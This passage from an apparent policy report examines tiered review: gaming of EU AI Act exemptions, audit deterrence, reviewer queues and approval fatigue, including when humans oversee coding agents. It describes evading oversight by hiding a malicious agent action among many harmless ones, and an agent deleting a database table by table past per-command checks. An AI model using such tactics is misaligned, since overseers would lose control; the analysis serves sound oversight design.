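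Misunderstanding therefore probably explains most of the misfiling that boards notice, but it may explain less of the rest, because successful gaming leaves no record at the board. An agency that relied on this evidence would put most of its effort into writing clearer questions, but would still verify the few facts that can move a serious case into a light tier.

### The EU's exception for listed systems

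The EU's AI Act contains an official route to lighter treatment. The provider of a system whose use is on the high-risk list can declare it not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes how narrow the conditions are. Applied to a benefits agency, they would probably work out like this:

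| Condition | Probably qualifies | Probably does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting claimants' letters by type | Ranking letters by how useful they are to the caseworker |
| Improving work a person has finished | Pointing out contradictions in a completed decision | Changing the amount the caseworker decided on |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding decisions that depart from a caseworker's usual practice | Replacing those decisions without proper human review |
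| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing a claimant's file | Recommending that the agency stop the payments |

Software that evaluates each claimant's finances would very likely stay high-risk, because systems that profile people cannot use the exception. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider also cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to take part in the decision, because that does not change the system's purpose.

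The provider decides alone whether the exception applies, but it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and must register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection board and data protection supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) warned that the change would encourage providers to claim the exception improperly to avoid public scrutiny. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also objected that customers would find it harder to check the systems they use.

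The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the requirement. But the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 shortened the registration entry. Providers must still register the system's name, purpose and status and the condition they rely on, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. They no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or briefly summarize their grounds, as the earlier version in Statewatch's *Annex II* required.

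The missing summary makes the register less useful for detecting misclassification. An entry such as "supports the processing of benefit claims; preparatory task" could describe either a harmless index of documents or software that recommends terminations. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a journalist or a claimants' group cannot insist on seeing it. For police, migration and border systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 makes the entry non-public and does not require it to state the condition, according to the copy on SpringLex.

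The European Commission's *Article 80* requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider wrongly used the exception. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline or face fines. A provider that misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements is liable to fines even if it later complies.

This separates misunderstanding from gaming, which is fair to honest providers, but it requires the authority to prove a motive. A provider that can pass off its choice as a mistake risks little more than having to comply later. The written assessment helps because it records the provider's reasoning before anyone challenged it. If the provider described the software as a document index in the assessment but advertised "automatic eligibility decisions" in its sales brochure, an honest mistake is hard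 to believe. The classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet know how well this will work.

### Splitting a system into harmless parts

A provider could try to escape the high-risk class by selling one system as several modules, each of which qualifies for the exception. Under the European Commission's draft, authorities would assess such modules together if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same would apply to AI agents that work through linked actions.

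A module can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how a case is examined. Suppose the agency buys one program that reads incomes from payslips, another that uses those incomes to flag claimants for termination, and a third that forwards general inquiries to the right office. A misread income could lead to a wrongful termination, so the payslip reader probably belongs with the program that flags claimants, even though reading payslips looks like a narrow procedural task. The program that forwards inquiries can probably remain exempt.

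Any tiered system could adopt this test. The agency's intake form could ask which other systems will use a tool's output, and an officer could assign the connected tools to a tier together. A similar problem arises when an agent deletes a database one table at a time. Each deletion may look minor, so a check that considers each command separately can miss the overall effect.

### Discretion in New York and in US federal agencies

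New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, does not require employers to tell anyone when they decide that it does not apply to them. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer that considers its tool one input among many can conclude that its tool is not covered.

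For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have used no such tools, decided theirs fell outside the law, or broken it, and an outsider cannot tell which. The low count therefore strongly suggests that the law is hard to check, but it is weak evidence of gaming.

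Official enforcement did little to settle the matter. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the agency had found one. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know about, and the agency received only two complaints in two years.

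US federal agencies have similar discretion but must leave more of a record. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, counts a use of AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about access to important government benefits. An agency can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but it must document that decision. After a written risk assessment, its chief AI officer can also waive a particular safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and publish a summary of them.

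The phrase "principal basis" lets an agency describe its software favourably, by saying that the software only advises and a caseworker decides. An auditor can test this claim by counting how often caseworkers depart from the software's advice. If they follow it in 99 of 100 cases and spend a minute on each, the software's output is probably the principal basis for the decisions, however the agency describes it. An auditor can start with the inventories that agencies publish of their AI uses, looking at the uses an agency has declared not high-impact and those for which it has granted waivers.

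### Standing permissions for coding agents

Users of coding agents can remove review in advance by writing an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain types of commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written such a rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

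Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming tool such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the second kind of rule also permits almost anything in practice. Together these groups make up nearly all users who had written a rule.

This doesn't look much like gaming in the usual sense. The users did not deceive a reviewer, because they were the reviewers, and the software offered them the option. Some of it may be misunderstanding, since a rule that allows Python looks narrower than it is. Convenience probably explains more. Users seem willing to review when the question is worth their time. They approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, and people who only wanted to avoid review would presumably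 have approved the plans as well.

But the comparison is inconclusive. Plans may need correcting more often than commands, and users may reject a plan because it would produce poor software rather than because it is dangerous. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people were tired of the prompts.

An operator could test whether prompt overload drives users to write broad rules by removing half of the harmless prompts for a random group of users. If it does, that group should write fewer broad rules over the following months. If the group writes as many as before, users probably want no review at all.

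The motive matters less when other people bear the risk. A hobbyist who bypasses the checks on a personal laptop mostly endangers their own files, but a programmer at the benefits agency who does the same just to save a few clicks could expose claimants' bank details. The agency should therefore reduce needless prompts and prevent individual programmers from allowing every command on machines that hold claimants' data.

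### When a penalty deters gaming

Clearer questions and fewer prompts will not stop someone who games the system deliberately. For that person, the expected penalty has to exceed the saving. Let *q* be the probability that an audit examines the case, *F* the penalty and *s* the saving from lighter review. If an audit always detects gaming, the expected penalty is *q* × *F*, and gaming does not pay when

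*q* × *F* > *s*, or equivalently *F* > *s* ÷ *q*

At an audit rate of 2%, the penalty must be more than 50 times the saving. If audits detect only a fraction *d* of the gaming in the cases they examine, the condition becomes *q* × *d* × *F* > *s*, where *q* is the audit rate, *F* is the penalty and *s* is the saving.

Suppose a full committee review takes one of the agency's departments 20 extra hours of work, which costs $900. This table shows the penalty that would just cancel out the saving from a lighter review.

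| Audit rate | If audits always detect gaming | If audits detect 60% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| 25% | $3,600 | $6,000 |
| 100% | $900 | $1,500 |

The calculation assumes that a department caught by an audit keeps its saving, *s*. If it must go through the full review in addition to the penalty, it loses that saving, and the penalty required at a 2% audit rate falls slightly, to 49 times *s*.

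Making lies more expensive also helps. If the form requires test results that would take $600 of work to fake, gaming saves only $300, and the penalty needed to deter it at a 2% audit rate drops from $45,000 to $15,000. The two boards that asked the GAO's investigators for evidence stopped them this way, even though they didn't suspect fraud.

An agency cannot easily fine its own departments, but it can take away their access to the light tier. Suppose a department submits 12 proposals a year that belong there. Sending all of them to the committee for a year would cost the department $10,800, so an audit rate just above 8.3% would deter it from deliberately misclassifying one additional proposal to get lighter review.

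A weakness of this penalty is that it does not grow with the number of offences. At an audit rate of 10%, a department that games five proposals in a year saves $4,500. It has a 41% chance of being caught at least once, so its expected loss is about $4,420 and it comes out slightly ahead. If the agency responds to one detected case by sending all five proposals to the committee, the department's expected saving drops to about $2,660, which is less than its expected loss.

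The EU's fines can be much larger, but so can the savings from escaping the high-risk class. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure applies to large companies. Suppose a provider saves €300,000 by escaping the high-risk class. A fine of €15 million would deter it if the chance of detection were above 2%, but a fine of €1 million would do so only above 30%. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized businesses, which make up most companies in the EU, and the European Union's 2026 amendment extends this to companies just above that size limit. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 10% to deter it from seeking the same saving.

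The condition also assumes that applicants know the audit rate and calculate sensibly. Many will not, and some will overestimate their chance of escaping detection. An agency that wants deterrence should therefore announce that it audits, publish anonymised results and set penalties well above the minimum.

But very large penalties also affect honest applicants who are unsure which tier applies. At a 2% audit rate and a penalty of 50 times the saving, an applicant who sees a 10% chance of having misread the criteria faces an expected penalty of only a tenth of the saving, and will still choose the light tier. If the penalty is 500 times the saving, the expected penalty equals the saving, and many such applicants will choose full review to be safe. The agency can avoid this by promising not to penalise anyone who gave accurate facts and asked an officer about the tier before submitting. Answering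 a question might take ten minutes of staff time, costing $7.50, and the agency can use recurring questions to identify which criteria need rewriting.

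## Keeping the review load within reviewers' capacity

Applicants who choose full review to be safe add to the reviewers' work, as does sorting software that flags too many harmless cases. When reviewers have more work than they can handle properly, either cases wait in a queue or reviewers give each case less attention. An auditor can detect a queue by counting the waiting cases. Fatigue is harder to detect, because the record of an approval looks the same whether the reviewer considered the case carefully or was tired and approved it without reading it.

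### How much time boards spend on a study

*Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) describes ethics boards' workload in detail, though its data are old. The 491 American boards it covers together carried out about 284,000 reviews a year in the mid-1990s, and the busiest tenth of them did 37% of the reviews.

| | Busiest tenth of boards | Quietest tenth |
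|---|---|---|
| Meeting time per new full-board study | 3 minutes | 21.3 minutes |
| Total working time per new study | 7.1 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Administrative staff's share of that time | 49% | 7% |
| Hours per board member per year | 108 | 28 |

Members and staff read applications before the meeting, so a study discussed for three minutes got more than three minutes of review. At the busiest boards, staff did about half of the work and probably caught incomplete applications early, so efficiency explains some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The busiest boards discussed a full-board study for less time than the 3.9 minutes the least busy boards spent on an expedited one.

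Only 4% of members thought that the workload might be harming the quality of review, while 47% called it heavy but manageable. This is weak reassurance, since members don't know about the problems they overlook. Brown (1998), then inspector general of the US health department, concluded in *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* that even boards with few studies reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". At both quiet and busy boards, more than 80% of the yearly re-reviews of ongoing studies ended in approval without changes. Perhaps most of the studies were fine, or perhaps nobody looked closely, and the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

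Newer national totals do not show whether members have become busier. PRIM&R's *RAND Corporation Report on IRB Demographics and Function*, a summary of a 2019 survey, gives totals of 818,125 active protocols and 30,229 board members. But one protocol can need several reviews or none in a given year, so the protocol count cannot be compared with the 284,000 reviews of the 1990s.

### Why queues grow suddenly

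Waiting times depend on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that the work takes up. If *u* is utilisation and one reviewer handles all the cases, queueing theory gives

average wait = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

When reviewers are busy 80% of the time, a case waits on average four times as long as a review takes. At 95%, it waits 19 times as long, because cases arrive in bunches and reviewers can only clear the resulting backlog in time that would otherwise be idle. Going from 80% to 95% removes three-quarters of that idle time.

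The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. The table applies the formula to 20-minute reviews and also shows the result for five reviewers who share one queue. Times are in working hours.

| Utilisation | Wait in review times, one reviewer | Wait, one reviewer | Wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
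|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 6 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits because each case goes to the first free reviewer. But waits still rise steeply as reviewers near full capacity, and the queue still grows for as long as cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them.

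Proportionate Review in the UK was briefly overloaded. According to the HRA, committees carried out 1,738 of these reviews in 2018, 831 in 2022 and 1,191 in 2025. The HRA attributes the fall partly to its efforts to get studies onto the right route and partly to changes in student research. The median review took 17 days in 2018 and 18 days in 2022, so reviews did not get faster when the number of studies halved. Perhaps the HRA arranged fewer sub-committee reviews as demand fell, or perhaps studies had spent little of the 17 days waiting in a queue.

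A sudden increase in applications did cause delays. Between August and November 2023, applications ran about 30% above normal, and the median time for October to December rose to 26 days, against a target of 21, before returning to normal the next quarter. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time can take on 25% more work before the queue grows without limit, while one who is busy 95% of the time can take on only 5% more. The HRA's figures don't show how busy its reviewers were, but a 30% surge would push even the first reviewer to 104% of capacity.

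American data also link workload to delay. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and the office finished its preparatory checks faster where committees met more often. With only five campuses, other differences between them could explain part of this. The study did not measure the quality of the reviews, so a faster campus may have been less thorough.

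### Why a lighter tier does not always save time

Lighter tiers usually save time, but often less than their designers would expect. The UK's lighter route took a median of 19 days between 2017 and 2020, compared with 30 for full review, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate ethics review*. At ten large VA boards, expedited reviews were on average 44 days shorter than full-board reviews, a substantial saving given the mean of 112 days, but exempt studies took about as long as full-board ones.

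| Where | Exempt | Expedited or equivalent | Full committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VA medical centre, 2009–2011 | 82 days | 85 days | 131 days |
| Boston University's medical campus, third quarter of 2026 | 7 days | 5 days | 22 days |
| World Health Organization, Ebola epidemic | – | 17 working days | 18 working days |

All figures in the table are medians. The differences are small partly because review is only one of the steps a study has to go through. The VA's exempt studies also needed approval from a research and development committee, and excluding that step, they were 21 days faster than full-board studies. In the UK, a Proportionate Review took a median of 20 days in 2025, but the wider approval that most health service studies in England and Wales need took 45.

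Applicants also cause delays. When the World Health Organization's committee reviewed Ebola studies, two members working alone reached a first decision in a median of four working days, compared with six for the full committee. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the staff responsible for the studies then took a median of about seven working days to reply in either case, more than a third of the total time. At the VA medical centre, investigators' slow replies accounted for 80% of the extreme delays.

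The light tier can have its own queue. The Boston University Medical Campus IRB's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* shows that exempt studies there spent no time with investigators, so all seven days passed in the board's office. The office completed 81 exempt reviews, 32 expedited reviews and nine full-board reviews in the quarter. If the same few people check all the exempt studies, a simple case can wait behind dozens of others.

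A designer who wants to save time should therefore measure how long each step takes before adding a lighter tier. If most of the delay comes from applicants' replies, clearer questions will help more than a smaller committee. The choice of board can also affect review time more than the tier does. The slowest and fastest of the ten VA boards differed by about 100 days, more than twice the gap between expedited and full-board review.

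### When reviewers stop reading

A reviewer of an AI agent's actions can avoid a queue by clicking "approve", and some evidence suggests that many do. Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in August 2026, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

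The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have been a poor backup for the software. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

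Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% of the commands while they were still fresh. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have understood the commands.

The testers may also not have cared, since they worked in an artificial environment where deleting a file would not have harmed them. They did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The gap is large enough that auto mode probably does catch more clearly dangerous commands than a typical user, but 13.6% is a poor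 estimate of how well an engineer protects a live database.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who had to approve an agent's actions rejected about 60% of the 238 prompts they saw for actions that went beyond the task. The tasks and commands differed, so the two results do not conflict, but they show how much a reviewer's catch rate depends on the setting.

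Evidence from ordinary work is less controlled but points the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for an agent called Devin, and changed by no more than two points for two others. Among people who reviewed the work of several agents, the rise was similar for each agent examined, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the reviewers changed, rather than one agent's code. All the agents may have improved over the same months, though, in which case more approvals would be justified. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did describe growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

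Many users respond to overload by giving up review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the agent was running on automatic approval, in some cases because users faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Counting only the prompts that tired users approve would understate the damage from overload, because it would miss the users who had stopped reviewing.

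### What a model of fatigue implies

If attention runs out, sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. Turan explored this with a simple model. Software scores each of the 125 agent actions described earlier for risk, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to one reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If *n* is the number of reviews so far,

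chance of catching = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action through the 25th review, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions the software should escalate.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the software escalates everything |
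|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating all 125 lets 57% through, because harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. The failure rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, which the software scored poorly.

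Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The finding that full escalation is worse follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. On this curve, reviewers start out perfect and do not recover after a break.

The results from Anthropic's testers support the decline in the catch rate but not its starting point. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% afterwards. Escalating everything would then catch 9.8% of them. Escalating only 80 actions would catch more if those 80 included at least 78% of the dangerous ones, and fewer otherwise. So for a reviewer who is inattentive from the start, the best share to escalate depends mainly on how well the software sorts actions, and human review provides little protection under either policy.

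The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the software escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. These numbers depend on the same assumed curve, but the strategy would work against any reviewer whose attention declines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

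### The benefits agency's hours

Backlogs are a greater risk to the benefits agency than reviewer fatigue. Each caseworker reviews about nine reductions per working day, at 20 minutes each, which is very different from clicking through 50 prompts in a session. But the agency's original plan used all of its 600 hours a month, so any illness or surge in cases would create a backlog that the caseworkers could never work off.

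A ceiling of 80% would limit planned work to 480 hours, which is also what the agency has when one of its five caseworkers is away. The panels and single reviews take 450 hours. The remaining 30 hours would be enough to audit 180 renewals, or one in 50 instead of one in ten.

This is a large cut, but the agency can reduce its effect. Audits can usually wait a few days, but a claimant whose payments are at stake may not be able to, so caseworkers can do extra audits in quiet weeks and drop them when urgent cases arrive. The agency should still guarantee the 180, or audits will stop in the busiest months, when rushed staff probably make the most mistakes. The boundary checks proposed earlier, on renewals with slightly changed payments, would take more than 33 hours including the reviews they lead to, so the agency cannot fit in both these checks and the audits.

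The plan leaves almost no room for over-classification. The table shows what happens if the software wrongly sends some of the 9,000 renewals to single review, not counting time for audits.

| Renewals wrongly sent to single review | Extra hours | Total hours | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 450 | 75% |
| 1% (90 cases) | 30 | 480 | 80% |
| 5% (450 cases) | 150 | 600 | 100% |
| 10% (900 cases) | 300 | 750 | 125% |

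A 1% error rate already uses up the time for audits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that when most of an AI agent's actions are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check them. A designer should therefore convert any proposed false-alarm rate into hours of review before accepting it.

At 10%, the backlog would grow by 150 hours a month, or 450 single reviews. The caseworkers could prevent this by working faster, but if they didn't cut the panels' time, they would have 15 minutes for each single review instead of 20. Suppose this lowered their chance of catching an error in a reduction from 50% to 40%. By the agency's estimates, the reviews of reductions would then avert $3,600 less harm a month, while reviewing the 900 renewals would avert at most $225. The agency would look more careful because it reviewed twice as many cases, but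 it would protect claimants less.

### Comparing the remedies

The agency could respond to this overload in several ways. The table starts from the 750 hours of work and aims for 80% utilisation.

| Remedy | What the agency would do | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers | Correct the sorting rule so that it misplaces 1% of renewals instead of 10% | Work falls to 480 hours |
| Batching | Group the 900 renewals by cause, check 90 in full, and release the rest if all 90 are routine | Work falls to 480 hours |
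| Load cap | Stop at 480 hours | 810 single reviews remain undone |
| More staff | Hire three caseworkers, each working 120 hours | Costs $16,200 and averts at most $225 of harm |

Correcting the rule is clearly best here, because most of the extra work has no value. Hiring would make more sense if the 900 extra cases were real reductions, because reviewing them would avert about $18,000 of harm, slightly more than the new staff would cost.

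**Triggering review less often** also reduces fatigue, since reviewers see fewer harmless cases. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. All three companies sell AI agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on human reviewers gives their argument some support.

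An operator can also choose software that needs less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At the agency's volume, the first would require 960 more single reviews a month, or 320 more hours. An operator who compared only the systems' accuracy would have missed this difference.

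Ethics boards could cut some reviews too. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* examines studies that closed at Northwestern University in 2010 and 2011. Of 848 studies, 144 had never enrolled anyone, yet the board had to process 607 follow-up submissions for them. A board could ask for only a one-line status report until a study enrols its first participant.

A rule can remove the wrong triggers, especially if reviewers write it for their own convenience. In the experiment on overreaching agents, one group wrote standing rules in advance instead of approving every action. Among the first 94 participants, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual prompts did. An operator should therefore test a rule on past cases before relying on it instead of asking people.

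**Batching** means collecting requests and answering them together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes agents that do routine work on their own and keep a record of the decisions they should not make alone, for a person to review the next morning. The reviewer gets one period of concentrated work instead of scattered interruptions, and may notice a pattern across ten related requests that no single request would reveal.

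But batching lengthens the wait. If a committee meets ten times a year, an application that arrives at a random time waits 18 days on average for the next meeting. This may partly explain why the Californian offices worked faster where committees met more often. Batching also tempts reviewers to approve everything with one click. If the agency checks 90 of the 900 renewals and finds no errors, up to about 26 of the other 810 (3%) could still be in the wrong tier. That is acceptable for small errors in renewals but not for terminations.

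Load caps are the most direct defence against fatigue. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each risk tier over a set period. They advise operators to track the age of waiting requests, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each, and how often reviewers override the software or catch planted errors. If approvals per hour rose while overrides fell, that would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that the software had improved. Operators can tell which by checking whether reviewers still catch planted errors, since the right answers are known.

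Reid and colleagues want the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers once the load exceeds the cap. Without such a rule, an attacker could flood the queue and either get cases through unreviewed, if the excess is let through, or shut down the agency's work, if everything stops. The agency might therefore keep paying claimants at the old rate while a termination or reduction waits for review, and let over-classified renewals take effect after a quick check that the amount has not fallen.

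More staff is the obvious remedy when the work is valuable, but staff qualifications and the way studies are assigned may also matter. In the Californian data, approval was faster where a larger share of the staff had professional certification. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. Sending studies to whichever committee is free might therefore help more than hiring evenly across all 15.

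Adding reviewers shortens queues more than it reduces fatigue. If two people share 100 prompts, each reviews about 50, but Anthropic's testers were missing most dangerous commands well before their 50th prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and not letting anyone approve output they benefit from. The agency can do both at no extra cost. For example, caseworkers could alternate between panels, single reviews and audits during the week, and never audit renewals from their own caseload.

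## Deciding what each tier's review consists of

The benefits agency has set aside 1.5 person-hours for each termination and 20 minutes for each reduction, but it must still decide how caseworkers should use that time. A heavier tier is worth having only if the extra people and time change decisions that would otherwise have hurt someone. Ethics boards have used tiered review for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether the heavier tiers do this.

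### What researchers have measured

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards. Most measured who sat on the boards, how they worked, how long they took or how much their decisions varied. Very little of this work concerned the protection of participants, and Abbott and Grady concluded that research was still needed on how well the boards protected them.

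A larger search gave much the same result. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 studies, of which 147 examined administrative processes and only seven examined research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a measurable way. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of review procedures. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the two federal agencies overseeing the boards had not assessed the boards' effectiveness, largely because the agencies had not worked out how to do so.

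Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, explains why this is hard. A fair comparison would expose some people to research that nobody had reviewed. Even that would understate the boards' influence, because researchers already work in a system where review is expected. Rosenfeld therefore wants to judge boards on how complete and consistent their reviews are, rather than on the harm they prevent. By contrast, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count human oversight of AI as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The agency can apply that stricter standard, at least in part, by giving a panel and a single caseworker the same past terminations, including some that later proved wrong, and counting how many each would have stopped.

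### What boards change in a study

The best evidence on what full boards discuss comes from recordings of their meetings. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten American medical centres. They also read the applications to see which federal criteria each one had left unresolved for the board to discuss.

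| Topic | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Reviews that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 60% |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 57% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 54% |
| Privacy | 52 | 25% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 21% |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 13% |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2% |

Members may have thought about a topic without mentioning it, so the table probably overstates what they missed. But the boards questioned consent or asked for changes to it in 88% of reviews, and failed to compare risks with benefits in more than half of the reviews that needed it.

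British committees discussed a wider range of topics but asked mostly for changes to documents. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that in the year before the ethics officers started work, committees raised 1,378 issues in 110 applications, divided about equally among documents, ethics and study design. Of the 706 requests for revisions that followed, 457 concerned documents, 212 were for more information, and 37 were for a change in procedure. Only 24 of the 110 applications had to change a procedure. This split is rough, since rewriting a protocol can also change what happens to participants, and a clearer information sheet can protect someone who would refuse if they understood the risk.

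Elsewhere, boards changed even less. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, sent one protocol to 19 boards in Germany and Austria and another to 16. The boards asked for 65 changes to consent documents, of which 23 concerned wording and grammar and two concerned the risks of the intervention. Four boards commented on the protocols, and none of their comments led to an amendment. But most of the boards saw a version that the coordinating site's board had already corrected. Patel and colleagues report that all 14 hospitals that reviewed the pocket-card study approved its protocol and consent form without revisions, so the two full boards changed no more than the lighter reviews did.

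Some boards do change the studies they review. Kästner and colleagues cite two American studies in which 43% and 56% of boards asked for changes to the protocol. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that an Israeli military board required revisions to 134 of the 302 proposals it approved after deliberation, and that a third of the revisions were extra precautions for military volunteers. A generic checklist could easily miss that soldiers may find it hard to refuse a superior.

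There is even less evidence on what boards achieve by reviewing exempt studies. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined the policies of the 50 leading American research institutions and found that many put exempt research through the same process as other research. They call this over-compliance, but policies cannot show whether the reviews caught anything. Reviewing low-risk research can take a lot of staff time. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) spent about 4,680 staff hours on board review of one observational study at 43 VA clinics, or 109 hours per clinic. Since ten of the 60 exemptions in the VA sample described earlier were wrong, it seems sensible to check that a study really is exempt and then not review it further.

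In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz says staff could check consent forms and privacy safeguards against a list, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk. The agency can likewise have one caseworker check the paperwork before the panel meets.

### One reviewer or several

The ethics officers' reviews also show what a second reader adds, because an officer and a committee both read the same 100 applications. Both found a problem with the consent documents in 17 applications, the officer alone found one in 10, and the committee alone found one in 15. The committee therefore missed 10 of the 42 applications in which either found a problem, or nearly a quarter. The officers' extra findings had merit, since committees agreed with 123 of the 132 points that officers raised with them about participants' documents.

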